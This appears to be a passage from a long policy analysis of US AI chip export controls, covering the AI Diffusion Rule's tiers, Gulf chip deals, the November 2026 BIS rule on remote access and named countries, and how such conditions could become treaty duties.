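Negotiating country by country can be faster for a single buyer, but a tier system covers all countries sooner. The Saudi chip sales followed the May announcement by hours, although the Commerce Department took another six months to approve sales to Humain. At ten agreements a year, American officials would need about 15 years to cover the roughly 150 middle-tier countries. The draft of February 2026 would have reduced the number of negotiations by requiring them only for the largest clusters.

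Tiers also made it clearer what a buyer had to do. Anyone could read the quotas and the 19 paragraphs of conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule, whereas the main terms of the Gulf agreements became known largely through announcements and press reports. Tom's Hardware's two accounts differ on whether matching investment applied to Saudi Arabia. The tier system was no more transparent about the reasons for decisions, however. BIS never explained why Poland was in the middle tier, just as the Commerce Department did not explain in its letter to Anthropic what was wrong with Fable.

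The tiers and the bargains both treat buyers unequally. The tiers favored listed countries and companies headquartered in them, while bargains favor buyers that have something Washington wants. The UAE could offer investment on a scale that few governments can match, while a poorer country with better export controls might have less to offer. But a country can improve its offer, whereas BIS had not told middle-tier governments how to reach the first tier. Of the three approaches, the draft's size thresholds would have treated countries most equally, though the investment requirement still favored rich buyers.

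The government dropped its plan to enforce the tiers after 120 days. Bargains might last longer, because the companies and officials who made them have a reason to defend them, and a buyer that has invested in American data centers has allies among the people who work there. The investment also gives the US government more leverage, because an Emirati fund with billions of dollars in Texas would find it harder to walk away from a deal if Washington later asked for more.

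### Could a buyer rely on any of it?

The table lists the main changes from the announcement of the tiers to their formal repeal. National Law Review describes the repeal as part of a "long-awaited" rule.

| Date | What Washington did | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | Announced tiers, quotas and a worldwide license requirement | Chip buyers everywhere |
| May 13, 2025 | Stopped enforcement before companies had to comply, and warned against using Huawei's chips | Chip buyers everywhere |
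| July 2025 | Ordered a program to promote American AI packages | Buyers interested in a full package |
| November 2025 | Approved chip sales to G42 and Humain | Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| January 15, 2026 | Eased the review of H200-class sales to China | Buyers in China and Macau |
| Late February 2026 | Circulated a draft with duties based on cluster size | Chip buyers everywhere, if adopted |
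| March 2026 | Withdrew the draft | The same buyers |
| June 12, 2026 | Required licenses for foreign access to Mythos and Fable | In practice, every user of the two models |
| June 26, 2026 | Let approved American organizations use Mythos | Those organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| June 30, 2026 | Withdrew the license requirement for both models | Every user |
| November 19, 2026 | Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and required licenses for certain chips going to five named countries | Buyers in those countries, and some data centers elsewhere |

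That makes eleven changes in just over 22 months, but they did not all disturb buyers equally. A Polish company that wanted 5,000 H100s could legally buy them, without an enforced license requirement, throughout the period. The terms it faced stayed the same, although the terms it read about in the news changed four times. A Malaysian company was in the same position until November 2026, when its country was one of the five.

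But the Polish company could not have known this in advance. In February 2025 it had to plan for a quota, and a year later it might have had to plan for inspections. Either policy could have led it to choose a smaller data center or a different supplier, even though neither took effect. Microsoft had warned of this loss of confidence when it asked the administration to drop the caps.

Terms for Chinese buyers became easier while Washington continued to describe China as the main danger. A European company that used Fable, by contrast, lost it for almost three weeks, and no policy published before June 12 would have warned it. G42 and Humain had the most specific terms of any buyers, in licenses written for sales to them, but the sellers hold those licenses and BIS can revoke them.

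## The November 2026 rule and the states it names

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the export regulations and introduced two narrower controls. One covers data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed destinations. The other requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, with a comment period running to January 19, 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

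The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue it. Such a disagreement could matter to foreign companies because BIS has a lot of discretion over the license applications it handles. If BIS was the reluctant party, it may grant licenses more readily than Treasury and the National Security Council intended.

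Chinese companies could not easily buy advanced American chips before November, but they could rent them in other countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) mentions Southeast Asia in particular. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting abroad supplied about a quarter of China's AI computing power. The US government was also under pressure to act. Morrison Foerster noted predictions that Congress would intensely scrutinize how the administration dealt with chip diversion. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, linked the rule's timing to a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with ties to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The US government reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on an entity list.

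### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

The first control requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if the seller knows that the center gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, adding Yemen to the 23 on Covington's list from January 2025, and does not include Cyprus.

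In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Press reports round this to 750. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia processors, each with about 2.5 times the TPP of an H100, has roughly 2.8 million TPP, so four racks stay below the threshold and five exceed it.

The threshold is less than half of what one buyer could get each year through the small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule. It is also far below what a developer needs to train the largest models. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2025 rule began to control model weights. But this time BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and 760 chips can serve a lot of users.

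Suppose an operator in Norway has 5,000 H100s.

| What the operator does | Computing power that counts | License needed under the new control? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 500 chips to a Chinese games company | 7.9 million TPP | No |
| Lets the same company expand to 800 | 12.6 million TPP | Yes |
| Rents 400 to it in Norway and 400 at a linked center in Sweden | 12.6 million TPP | Yes |
| Rents 800 to a Norwegian firm that trains a model for a Chinese client | 12.6 million TPP | Yes, if the operator knows about the client |
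| Rents 800 to a Chinese retailer only to recommend products | 12.6 million TPP | Probably not, if the supplier files a report |

In the second case, the operator has to apply for the license because BIS treats the change in use as a transfer within the country, even though nobody ships anything and the operator may have bought its chips years earlier from another company. American operators have to apply too, since WilmerHale found no exception for data centers run by companies headquartered in the US.

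In the fourth case, according to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts computing power rented by a customer from outside the D:5 countries if that customer provides AI models to a company from one of them. On a broad reading, a Dutch software company that rents 800 chips and sells a chatbot service to one Chinese bank could put its cloud provider over the threshold.

The exception for product recommendations covers systems that only rank, filter or suggest things to users. A retailer that also used the chips to generate advertising images would lose the exception. Katten warned clients that the rule contradicts itself, because the preamble gives operators serving recommendation systems 90 days before they need a license, while the regulatory text exempts them.

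It is also unclear how to count several small customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same center, they have 14.2 million TPP between them. WilmerHale describes the threshold as applying to the combined total for all such companies, so the operator would need a license. Katten describes it as applying to each company separately and advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group.

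### Checking the customer's customers

A seller must get records of how the foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use and therefore needs a license, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller that ships without a license must also warn the recipient that it will need BIS's permission for any later change to a restricted use.

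The 2025 warning told cloud providers to question certain customers, but it did not tell them to check the answers. The new duty is stricter but still indirect, because the seller reviews the data center's checks and does not examine the customers itself. A customer that deceives the data center may therefore deceive the seller too. Katten suggests that operators put audit and termination rights in their contracts, and that lenders check compliance before they finance a data center. Lenders could end up enforcing the rule where BIS has no inspectors.

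BIS will consider license applications case by case but has not explained what it will weigh, so it is uncertain whether a center can get a license. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) interprets the case-by-case review as openness to granting them. A Chinese company that tries to buy the same chips usually faces a presumption of denial, so the US government is stricter about sales to such companies than about rentals. This fits an argument that defenders of the 2025 rule could make, that renting is safer than selling.

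### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. Legal 500 points out that the rule does not specify what happens to a center whose application is still pending at the deadline. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the license would lift.

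BIS's legal authority over renting remains doubtful because Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. But the threat to existing operators depends little on that authority, because BIS clearly can refuse to license their next shipment of chips. An operator that expects to need new chips has reason to obey even if it thinks it would win in court.

An existing rule requires a license for chips exported "for an entity" from Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now maintains that this rule has always covered data centers where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Unlike the new rule, it has no 12 million TPP threshold. If a center in Thailand bought 200 H100s in 2025 to rent 150 of them to a Chinese company, its supplier might have broken the law on BIS's reading, even though the center is well below the new limit.

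BIS urged companies to report their own past violations of the requirement. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and the companies have a reasonable defense based on BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. Katten recommended that companies consult a lawyer before disclosing violations.

### The five named countries

The second control depends on where the chips are going, regardless of who will use them. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur that wants eight H100s now needs its supplier to obtain a license, even if it will never rent them out. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which many people called overreaching, the hospital could have bought up to 1,700 a year after signing a statement. The new rule abolished that exception, and most of the others are not available for these countries, according to National Law Review. Small buyers in Malaysia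 are therefore worse off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule.

Large buyers may be better off, because there is no quota. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. The hospital's license may therefore depend on its government's record, which the hospital has no influence over.

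The five join about 40 countries whose buyers already needed licenses. BIS described their risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. A risk can be above normal and still be acceptable, so the two descriptions leave a government unsure how much it has to improve.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report identifies the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, the quantity, the TPP and the date. BIS will get much of the same information about other buyers from license applications, so it should be able to keep a fairly complete count of legal shipments to the five countries.

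The exemption is narrower than the treatment in 2025, when buyers from any first-tier country had a presumption of approval. A French or Japanese cloud company that builds in Johor now has to wait for licenses, while Amazon or Microsoft can build there without them. The American companies still need a license if they rent too much computing power to Chinese customers.

### The United Arab Emirates and Israel

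Accounts of the rule differ on how it treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS's summary names five countries but not the UAE. Holland & Knight lists the UAE with those five as subject to a new license requirement, whereas Legal 500 says the rule preserves the country's favorable treatment.

The two firms agree on the terms, however. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a license, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. No license is needed if the recipient and all the end users are on BIS's list of organizations approved to receive the chips without one. Data centers in the UAE that serve Chinese customers are still subject to the worldwide control.

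The disagreement is probably about what to compare the rule with. The UAE had needed licenses since 2023. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department loosened its controls on the country in July 2026, clearing the way for the Emirati government to get AI chips and oil and gas technology without a license. Legal 500 explains that BIS did this by changing its country groups. The November rule restored the license requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and if the UAE was no longer in any of them, BIS needed a separate provision to cover it. In that case, the provision would be new but wouldn't make the UAE's position much worse.

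A Malaysian buyer gets case-by-case review, while an Emirati buyer gets a presumption of approval. BIS has not published a comparison of how much diversion occurs in the two countries. The UAE had negotiated with Washington for more than a year and offered to invest in American data centers, which may explain its better terms as much as its enforcement does.

In Israel, the change affects chip designers. Most have no factories and pay a foundry, often in Taiwan, to make their chips. Since 2025, foundries have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless evidence shows otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption. It also requires the foundry, or the company that packages the chips, to get a license before sending restricted chips anywhere in the world, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized".

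BIS keeps a list of approved designers. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in the existing country groups A:1 and A:5 can become authorized. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight. Without that approval, a foundry would need a license to ship an Israeli start-up's chip even to a customer in Texas.

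### How a country can join the list

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but does not have to consult the country being added. BIS can also notify individual companies that they need licenses for particular shipments, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June. Its summary of the rule explains how countries can be added to the list but not how they can be removed.

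BIS went further and threatened governments directly. It will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider consequences that include:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the people and companies involved

The summary does not define "tolerate". A government might know about smuggling and ignore it, or it might have too few customs officers to stop it, and Washington would decide which had happened. Import restrictions could also hurt unrelated businesses, such as furniture makers, because of what the country's data center operators had done. The AI Diffusion Rule contained no comparable threat, since a middle-tier government that refused to give assurances would have kept its basic quota.

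### What returned from 2025

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where shipments needed a license | Worldwide, with exceptions | About 45 countries, plus data centers anywhere that serve Chinese and similar customers above the threshold |
| Listed close partners | 18 destinations | None for chip buyers |
| National quota | 50,000 H100 equivalents for most countries | None |
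| Small orders | 1,700 H100s a year without a license | Exception abolished |
| Companies favored for their headquarters | Those from the first tier | American ones, in the five named countries |
| Duties of foreign data centers | 19 paragraphs of conditions, for operators that sought approval | Customer checks, and licenses for restricted customers |
| Consequences for governments | A larger quota in return for assurances | License decisions that reflect their cooperation, and possible penalties |
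| Closed model weights | Controlled | Not controlled |

In the November 2026 rule, BIS again names countries and considers where a company's parent is headquartered. It again puts duties on foreign operators, but on different operators and for a different purpose. Under the 2025 rule, companies accepted security conditions to buy more chips, and those content with small orders could ignore the conditions. The new duties apply to operators because they possess the chips, even if they bought them before the rule existed.

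In November, BIS deleted the program for approved operators, including its physical security requirements, and put nothing similar in its place. As late as August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still had the program's conditions, such as 60 days' notice before a universal operator moved chips between countries. A data center in Poland can satisfy the new rule without guards, an assessor or a windowless server room, as long as its operator knows who the customers are. The new rule therefore does less to protect model weights from theft than the old one would have.

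In 2025, BIS required a license everywhere and then wrote exceptions. The 2026 rule covers only the countries it names, so Poland, Switzerland and India no longer need to know how the US ranks them unless it names them.

### How governments reacted

The week before BIS published the new rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials can compare the two figures. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling needs about 1.4 kilowatts, a center that reports 10,000 of them should use about 14 megawatts when it is busy. If it never uses more than 7 megawatts, officials would have reason to ask why, though some of the chips may just be idle.

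By December 1, Malaysia's deputy trade minister had promised to comply with the US rules. Singapore offered to facilitate US checks. That offer could be more useful to BIS than a general statement of support, because US officials have no police powers in Singapore and need local help to enter buildings or obtain company records. China threatened countermeasures, so operators with Chinese tenants now have to consider possible Chinese retaliation as well as the US rules.

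### Did the named states accept the rule?

Malaysia and Singapore were much more accommodating than Poland and the European Commission had been in 2025, but this doesn't show that governments have become more willing to accept American conditions. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore was among the loud critics of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the states that were have little to protest about now, since their companies can buy chips without a license. Better evidence would be a government that objected to the first rule and went along with the second.

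Dependence on American chips explains some of the cooperation. An operator in Johor that rented out 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour and kept them all busy would earn about $175 million a year. If a fifth of that came from Chinese tenants, turning them away would cost at most $35 million, and probably much less while other customers are short of chips. Defying BIS would put the whole business at risk when the hardware needs replacing. If Chinese tenants provided 70 percent of revenue, the operator would have about $123 million to lose and much more reason to fight, or to look for chips from Huawei.

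But middle-tier countries depended on American chips in 2025 too, and several of them complained anyway. The bigger change is that BIS now names particular countries as diversion risks. Poland could ask why it ranked below Germany without having to defend its own conduct. A government that BIS has named has to show that it is not letting chips through, and protesting too loudly would look bad if a rack of banned chips sold to a local customer then turned up in Shanghai, as happened in Malaysia's case. Singapore also has a reputation as a reliable place to do business, which is worth more to it than the rent from a few data centers. Offering to help with inspections is an easy way to protect that reputation.

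The narrower aim also makes cooperation easier. A quota would have limited what a country could build for itself, whereas the new rule mostly limits what its data centers can do for Chinese companies. A Malaysian minister can support that without giving up Malaysia's own AI plans, as long as BIS grants the licenses. If BIS refuses them or takes a year to decide, Malaysia could be worse off than under a quota, and its government might become less willing to cooperate.

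Governments may also have been polite about the rule out of fear. BIS weighs a government's cooperation when it decides on licenses for that government's companies, and has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A trade minister who thought the rule was illegitimate would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Polite statements are therefore weak evidence either way, since governments that agree with the rule and governments that are afraid of it would both be expected to make them.

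Behavior that BIS did not ask for would be better evidence. If Malaysia applied its disclosure rules as strictly to Huawei's chips as to Nvidia's, or kept the rules after the United States removed it from the list, that would suggest it wanted to know what was in its data centers for its own reasons. Malaysia announced its rules before the US rule came out, which points slightly in this direction, but it may have seen the US rule coming and hoped to be left off the list.

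Nobody could have learned much more by early December. Existing operators had until February to get their licenses, and a promise to comply is not tested until BIS refuses a license to an important local company. It will take longer to find out whether fewer chips are reaching China, because the monthly reports and license applications will show only legal shipments.

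## How an exporter's conditions would have to change to become treaty duties

Malaysia promised to comply with the November 2026 rule, which it had not helped write, and the United States promised nothing in return. A treaty would have needed Malaysia's consent and bound the United States as well.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main written rules on how treaties work. Under article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. A state outside the treaty takes on an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing (article 35). It can gain a right more easily, because the parties may presume that it accepts unless it indicates otherwise (article 36). The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

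These articles do not stop suppliers from agreeing among themselves to limit a buyer's chips. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agree by treaty to sell Brazil no more than 50,000 H100s. Because Brazil has not signed, it does not have to admit inspectors, pass export controls or turn down chips from elsewhere. But treaty law still allows the three suppliers to bind each other to the cap, and Brazilian companies end up with no more chips than if the cap were a condition of sale. The treaty would help Brazil only if the suppliers also meant to guarantee it those 50,000 chips. Brazil could then claim them under article 36 without signing.

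A treaty can also bind a state that signed it reluctantly. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. The governments that drafted the convention left economic pressure out of that article and condemned it only in a separate declaration. If Washington told Brazil to sign or go without chips, and Brazil signed, the treaty would probably be valid.

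A treaty would still give Brazil fixed terms. An exporter can change its conditions before the next shipment, but a party to a treaty generally needs the other parties' agreement to amend it. Under article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party also cannot use its own law to justify a breach.

### Trade law and country tiers

Most countries in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so they already had a treaty with the United States that covers exports. Two articles of the WTO's main agreement on goods, the GATT, conflict with country tiers. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country must give it to the same exports bound for all other members. BIS let sellers ship chips to France without a license but not to Poland. Article XI prohibits limits on exports other than taxes and similar charges,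 expressly including quotas and licenses. The United States could not have switched to a tax, because its Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The United States would rely on article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must fall into one of a few categories, such as measures on supplies for a military establishment or measures taken in war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country judges for itself whether its action qualifies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019 in a transit dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that panels can decide whether an emergency exists, and that the measure must be plausibly connected to it.

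On the panel's reading, the tiers would be easier to defend for some countries than for others. The United States has no emergency in its relations with Portugal, so it would have to argue that tension with China counts as one and that limits on Portugal help keep chips from China. That argument is harder to make when ten other EU members can buy chips without limit and Portugal shares a customs union with them.

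A ruling against the United States might have changed little. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected American security arguments for steel and aluminum tariffs, and the United States appealed. The WTO's appeals body has not had enough members to hear cases since 2019, because the United States blocks appointments, so the rulings never became binding. China also filed a complaint about the first chip controls in December 2022, and the controls stayed in place.

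Moving the tiers into a new treaty would not remove the problem. The parties could agree not to sue each other, but by the logic of article 34 they could not give up the WTO rights of countries outside the treaty. In 2003, WTO members solved a similar problem by granting a waiver for the Kimberley Process, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with outsiders. A waiver for chips would need support from at least three-quarters of the members. Article XXI exempts action under the UN Charter to keep the peace, so exporters could also ask the UN Security Council for a binding decision, but China or Russia could veto it.

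### Whose law applies abroad

States generally accept that a country can regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do, but they disagree about much of the regulation that goes further. Under the foreign direct product rule, for example, the United States claims authority over a chip because it was made with US technology, even if a Dutch company sells it to a Czech one and no American takes part.

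Allies have resisted this kind of claim before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, some governments ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Washington lifted the controls within months. The EU later passed a law that forbids its companies to obey certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. Chinese rules from 2021 allow Beijing to issue similar prohibitions. A company subject to both an American control and a law against obeying it has to break one of them, and since it needs chips, it will often obey Washington.

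A treaty could avoid most of this dispute by having each government control exports from its own territory. The Netherlands would license the sale to the Czech company under Dutch law, and Czech officials would check where the chips went. But every important supplier would then have to take on duties. That includes Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced AI chips but which most countries do not recognize as a state.

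Taiwan's nuclear inspections offer a possible model. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

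### What the proposals want from exporters and importers

Treaty proposals rely on the same facts about chips that gave BIS its leverage. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can detect large clusters, count computing power and keep chips from particular users, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. They included an international registry of AI chips among possible policies, but warned that controls give other countries a reason to build separate supply chains.

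Haydn Belfield, one of that paper's main authors, sees the American controls of 2022 and 2023 as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips (quoted in Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Belfield proposes adding a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an accompanying international AI agency, domestic regulation based on computing power, and a US-led partnership of allies to build frontier AI. If the agreement followed its model closely, importers would accept inspections in return for access, and exporters would refuse to supply anyone who did not. The nuclear treaty has caused resentment for decades because it permanently exempts five states. A chip agreement that copied this exemption would revive Poland's complaint about rank.

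O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, asks more of exporters. He calculates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, and wants them to use that share to start a club with three commitments. All members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, for example by giving poorer members cash or paying for their access to models. Members would also keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous model weights from nonmembers. Importers would have to meet the same safety standards as everyone else, and a state that broke them could lose its membership and its supply.

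O'Keefe thinks governments are too protective of their AI industries to let an international agency regulate them. Members of the club he describes would therefore agree on standards and apply them through national law, and experts from a central organization and other members would check the results. He expects the club to begin as a group of exporters coordinating their controls, like the Western committee that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. He thinks that as the system became more important, smaller exporters might want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful ones. Neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor the order against Anthropic had such procedures.

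The draft by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. It therefore tries to stop development everywhere, including in the United States. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In the institute's version:

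- Only parties may own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.
- Each party must declare every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents within 120 days and update its register at least every 90 days.
- A technical body must receive 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and approve it. Approval is the presumption for transfers between parties.
- Chipmaking equipment has no such presumption. A sale requires consensus in an executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China.
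- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 operations, and runs above 10^22 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Scher and colleagues define an H100 equivalent as 15,824 TPP, almost exactly the rate BIS used, but they apply it to far smaller quantities. BIS asked for a close partner's certificate once a buyer reached about 16,000 H100s, a thousand times the 16 H100s in the draft's clusters. The draft's threshold is small because of its training limit. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

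This draft places unusually heavy duties on the exporter. A Chinese inspector could stop an American company's training run in Texas, and an American inspector could do the same in Shanghai. Each of the two governments could also veto the technical body's decisions, while Poland or Brazil would have no veto and no guaranteed seat on the council. The draft therefore puts the United States and China on a much more equal footing with each other than with other countries. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up the American lead and that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

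The existing coalition is looser. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar joining the same American-led framework, apparently Pax Silica, within 48 hours in January 2026. Both had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier a year earlier. Pax Silica is a political declaration, so membership may improve a country's standing in Washington but does not give it a legal right to chips.

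Woodward and Rogoyski want importers to have some rights of this kind. They recommend that governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies when supply stops, as they already do for energy and defense equipment. Exporters would also agree not to use access as a weapon. Woodward and Rogoyski mainly discuss access to AI models, but chip buyers would benefit from the same terms.

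### Three ways to write tiers into a treaty

Governments could turn country tiers into treaty duties by adopting the exporter's list, by agreeing on criteria that each exporter applies, or by letting a joint body decide. O'Keefe's club is closest to using agreed criteria, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft uses a joint body.

| | Exporter's list | Agreed criteria | Joint body |
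|---|---|---|---|
| How a country moves up | It persuades the exporter | It passes a published test | It persuades the body, which may use a test |
| What the exporter owes | Sales to listed countries, if the treaty requires them | Reasons for refusals, and licenses for countries that pass | Whatever the body requires, possibly including limits at home |
| Who verifies | The exporter | The exporter, with outside review of its findings | The body's own inspectors |
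| Who can change the terms | The exporter, if it controls the list | All parties together | The body, by vote or consensus |
| What limits a sudden exit | A notice period | A notice period, plus licenses already issued | A notice period, plus inspections that continue |

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the first-tier countries, and turning them into treaty criteria would take considerable work. The first reason, preventing diversion, could become a test that an outsider could check. For instance, a country might pass if its law requires a license to re-export advanced chips, its customs service records their serial numbers, and it lets inspectors into a data center within ten days. The second reason, that firms in a country would use AI in ways that serve shared interests, could not become a similar test. The parties would have to drop it or admit that membership is partly political.

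The November 2026 rule is already somewhat closer to using criteria, because BIS weighs a country's export controls, but it does not set a threshold for passing. O'Keefe's model for setting and checking standards is the Financial Action Task Force, whose member governments assess each other's anti-money-laundering laws. This kind of peer review would make it harder for an exporter to fail a country for unrelated reasons. But it would be slow, since reviewers would need to visit every country that wanted to move up a tier.

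A duty to supply chips is hard to write because governments don't make them. The United States cannot promise that Nvidia will sell 50,000 chips to Poland, but it could promise to decide on a license within 60 days or not to refuse one. It could also promise not to put its own buyers first in a shortage. In January 2026 it did the opposite by making exporters certify that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order.

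Limits on the exporter itself are easier to write, but the exporter is less likely to accept them. A modest clause would hold American data centers to the same security standards as foreign ones, so that the law would not require stronger protection for a model in Chile than in Texas. BIS came close to this when it promised not to stop approved operators from renting out chips to run models unless it restricted Americans too. Under a treaty, the other parties could hold the United States to that promise.

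How well anyone could verify these duties depends on what they want to know. Counting declared chips needs no new technology. Suppose a country declares 50,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who checks 150 serial numbers at random has this chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95 percent

That works for registered chips but not for undeclared ones. To find those, governments would have to rely on sales records, power use, informants and intelligence. Verifying what the chips are doing is harder still. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and concluded that the ones a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips to count operations, are the least mature. One estimate he cites is 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Software can already recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent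 accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

The joint body has an advantage in verification because it could share its findings with host governments, which had no right to see operators' reports under the AI Diffusion Rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would only partly fix this, because it requires the technical body to pass all its information to the United States and China but does not require the same for other parties. Either of those two governments could also block a surprise inspection, since the council has to approve each one by consensus.

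Being able to amend a limit matters more for computing power than for most things that treaties restrict. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for three years, a frontier training run would use 64 times as much, and a cap that once allowed a full run would allow less than 2 percent of one. Exporters can adjust their own lists quickly, while a treaty that needs every party's approval may take years to change. Scher and colleagues propose letting the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

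If an exporter leaves the treaty, the importer's data centers keep running but slowly become obsolete. An importer that leaves keeps its chips, and O'Keefe warns that generous benefit-sharing could be destabilizing if a country can take the chips and model weights and then defect. A balanced exit clause would require a departing exporter to honor the licenses it had already issued, and a departing importer to keep admitting inspectors for as long as it used chips received under the treaty.

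### The country cap as a treaty clause

The AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 790 million TPP put no duty on anyone in the buying country, so treaty drafters adapting it would first have to decide who owes the duty. Exporters could promise not to sell more than the cap, or the buying country could promise not to have more than that.

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Poland are negotiating. With the exporter's list, the clause might read:

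> Each exporting Party shall license no more than 790 million TPP in any three-year period to a Party outside the first tier. The first tier consists of the Parties that the United States lists.

With agreed criteria:

> An exporting Party may cap exports to a Party that does not meet the criteria in Annex A at 790 million TPP in any three-year period, and shall give written reasons within 60 days. It shall set no cap for a Party that meets the criteria.

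With a joint body:

> No Party shall allow more computing power on its territory than the Council has allocated to it. The Council sets allocations every three years. If it cannot agree, the previous allocation continues.

Suppose Germany is in the first tier, Poland is outside it, and Poland has received 600 million TPP, or 38,000 H100s. Poland can still get 12,000 more H100s.

#### A new government in Washington

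If a new American president had wanted to halve Poland's compute cap and limit Germany for the first time, BIS could have done both under the AI Diffusion Rule by amending a regulation.

The exporter's-list clause protects Poland's cap of 790 million, because that figure is written into the treaty, but it doesn't protect Germany, which the United States can remove from the list. If it did, the treaty would require Dutch and Japanese exporters to limit their sales to Germany too, so the clause is more dangerous for Germany than a purely American rule. The negotiators could freeze the list on the day of signature, but then Poland would need every party's agreement to join it.

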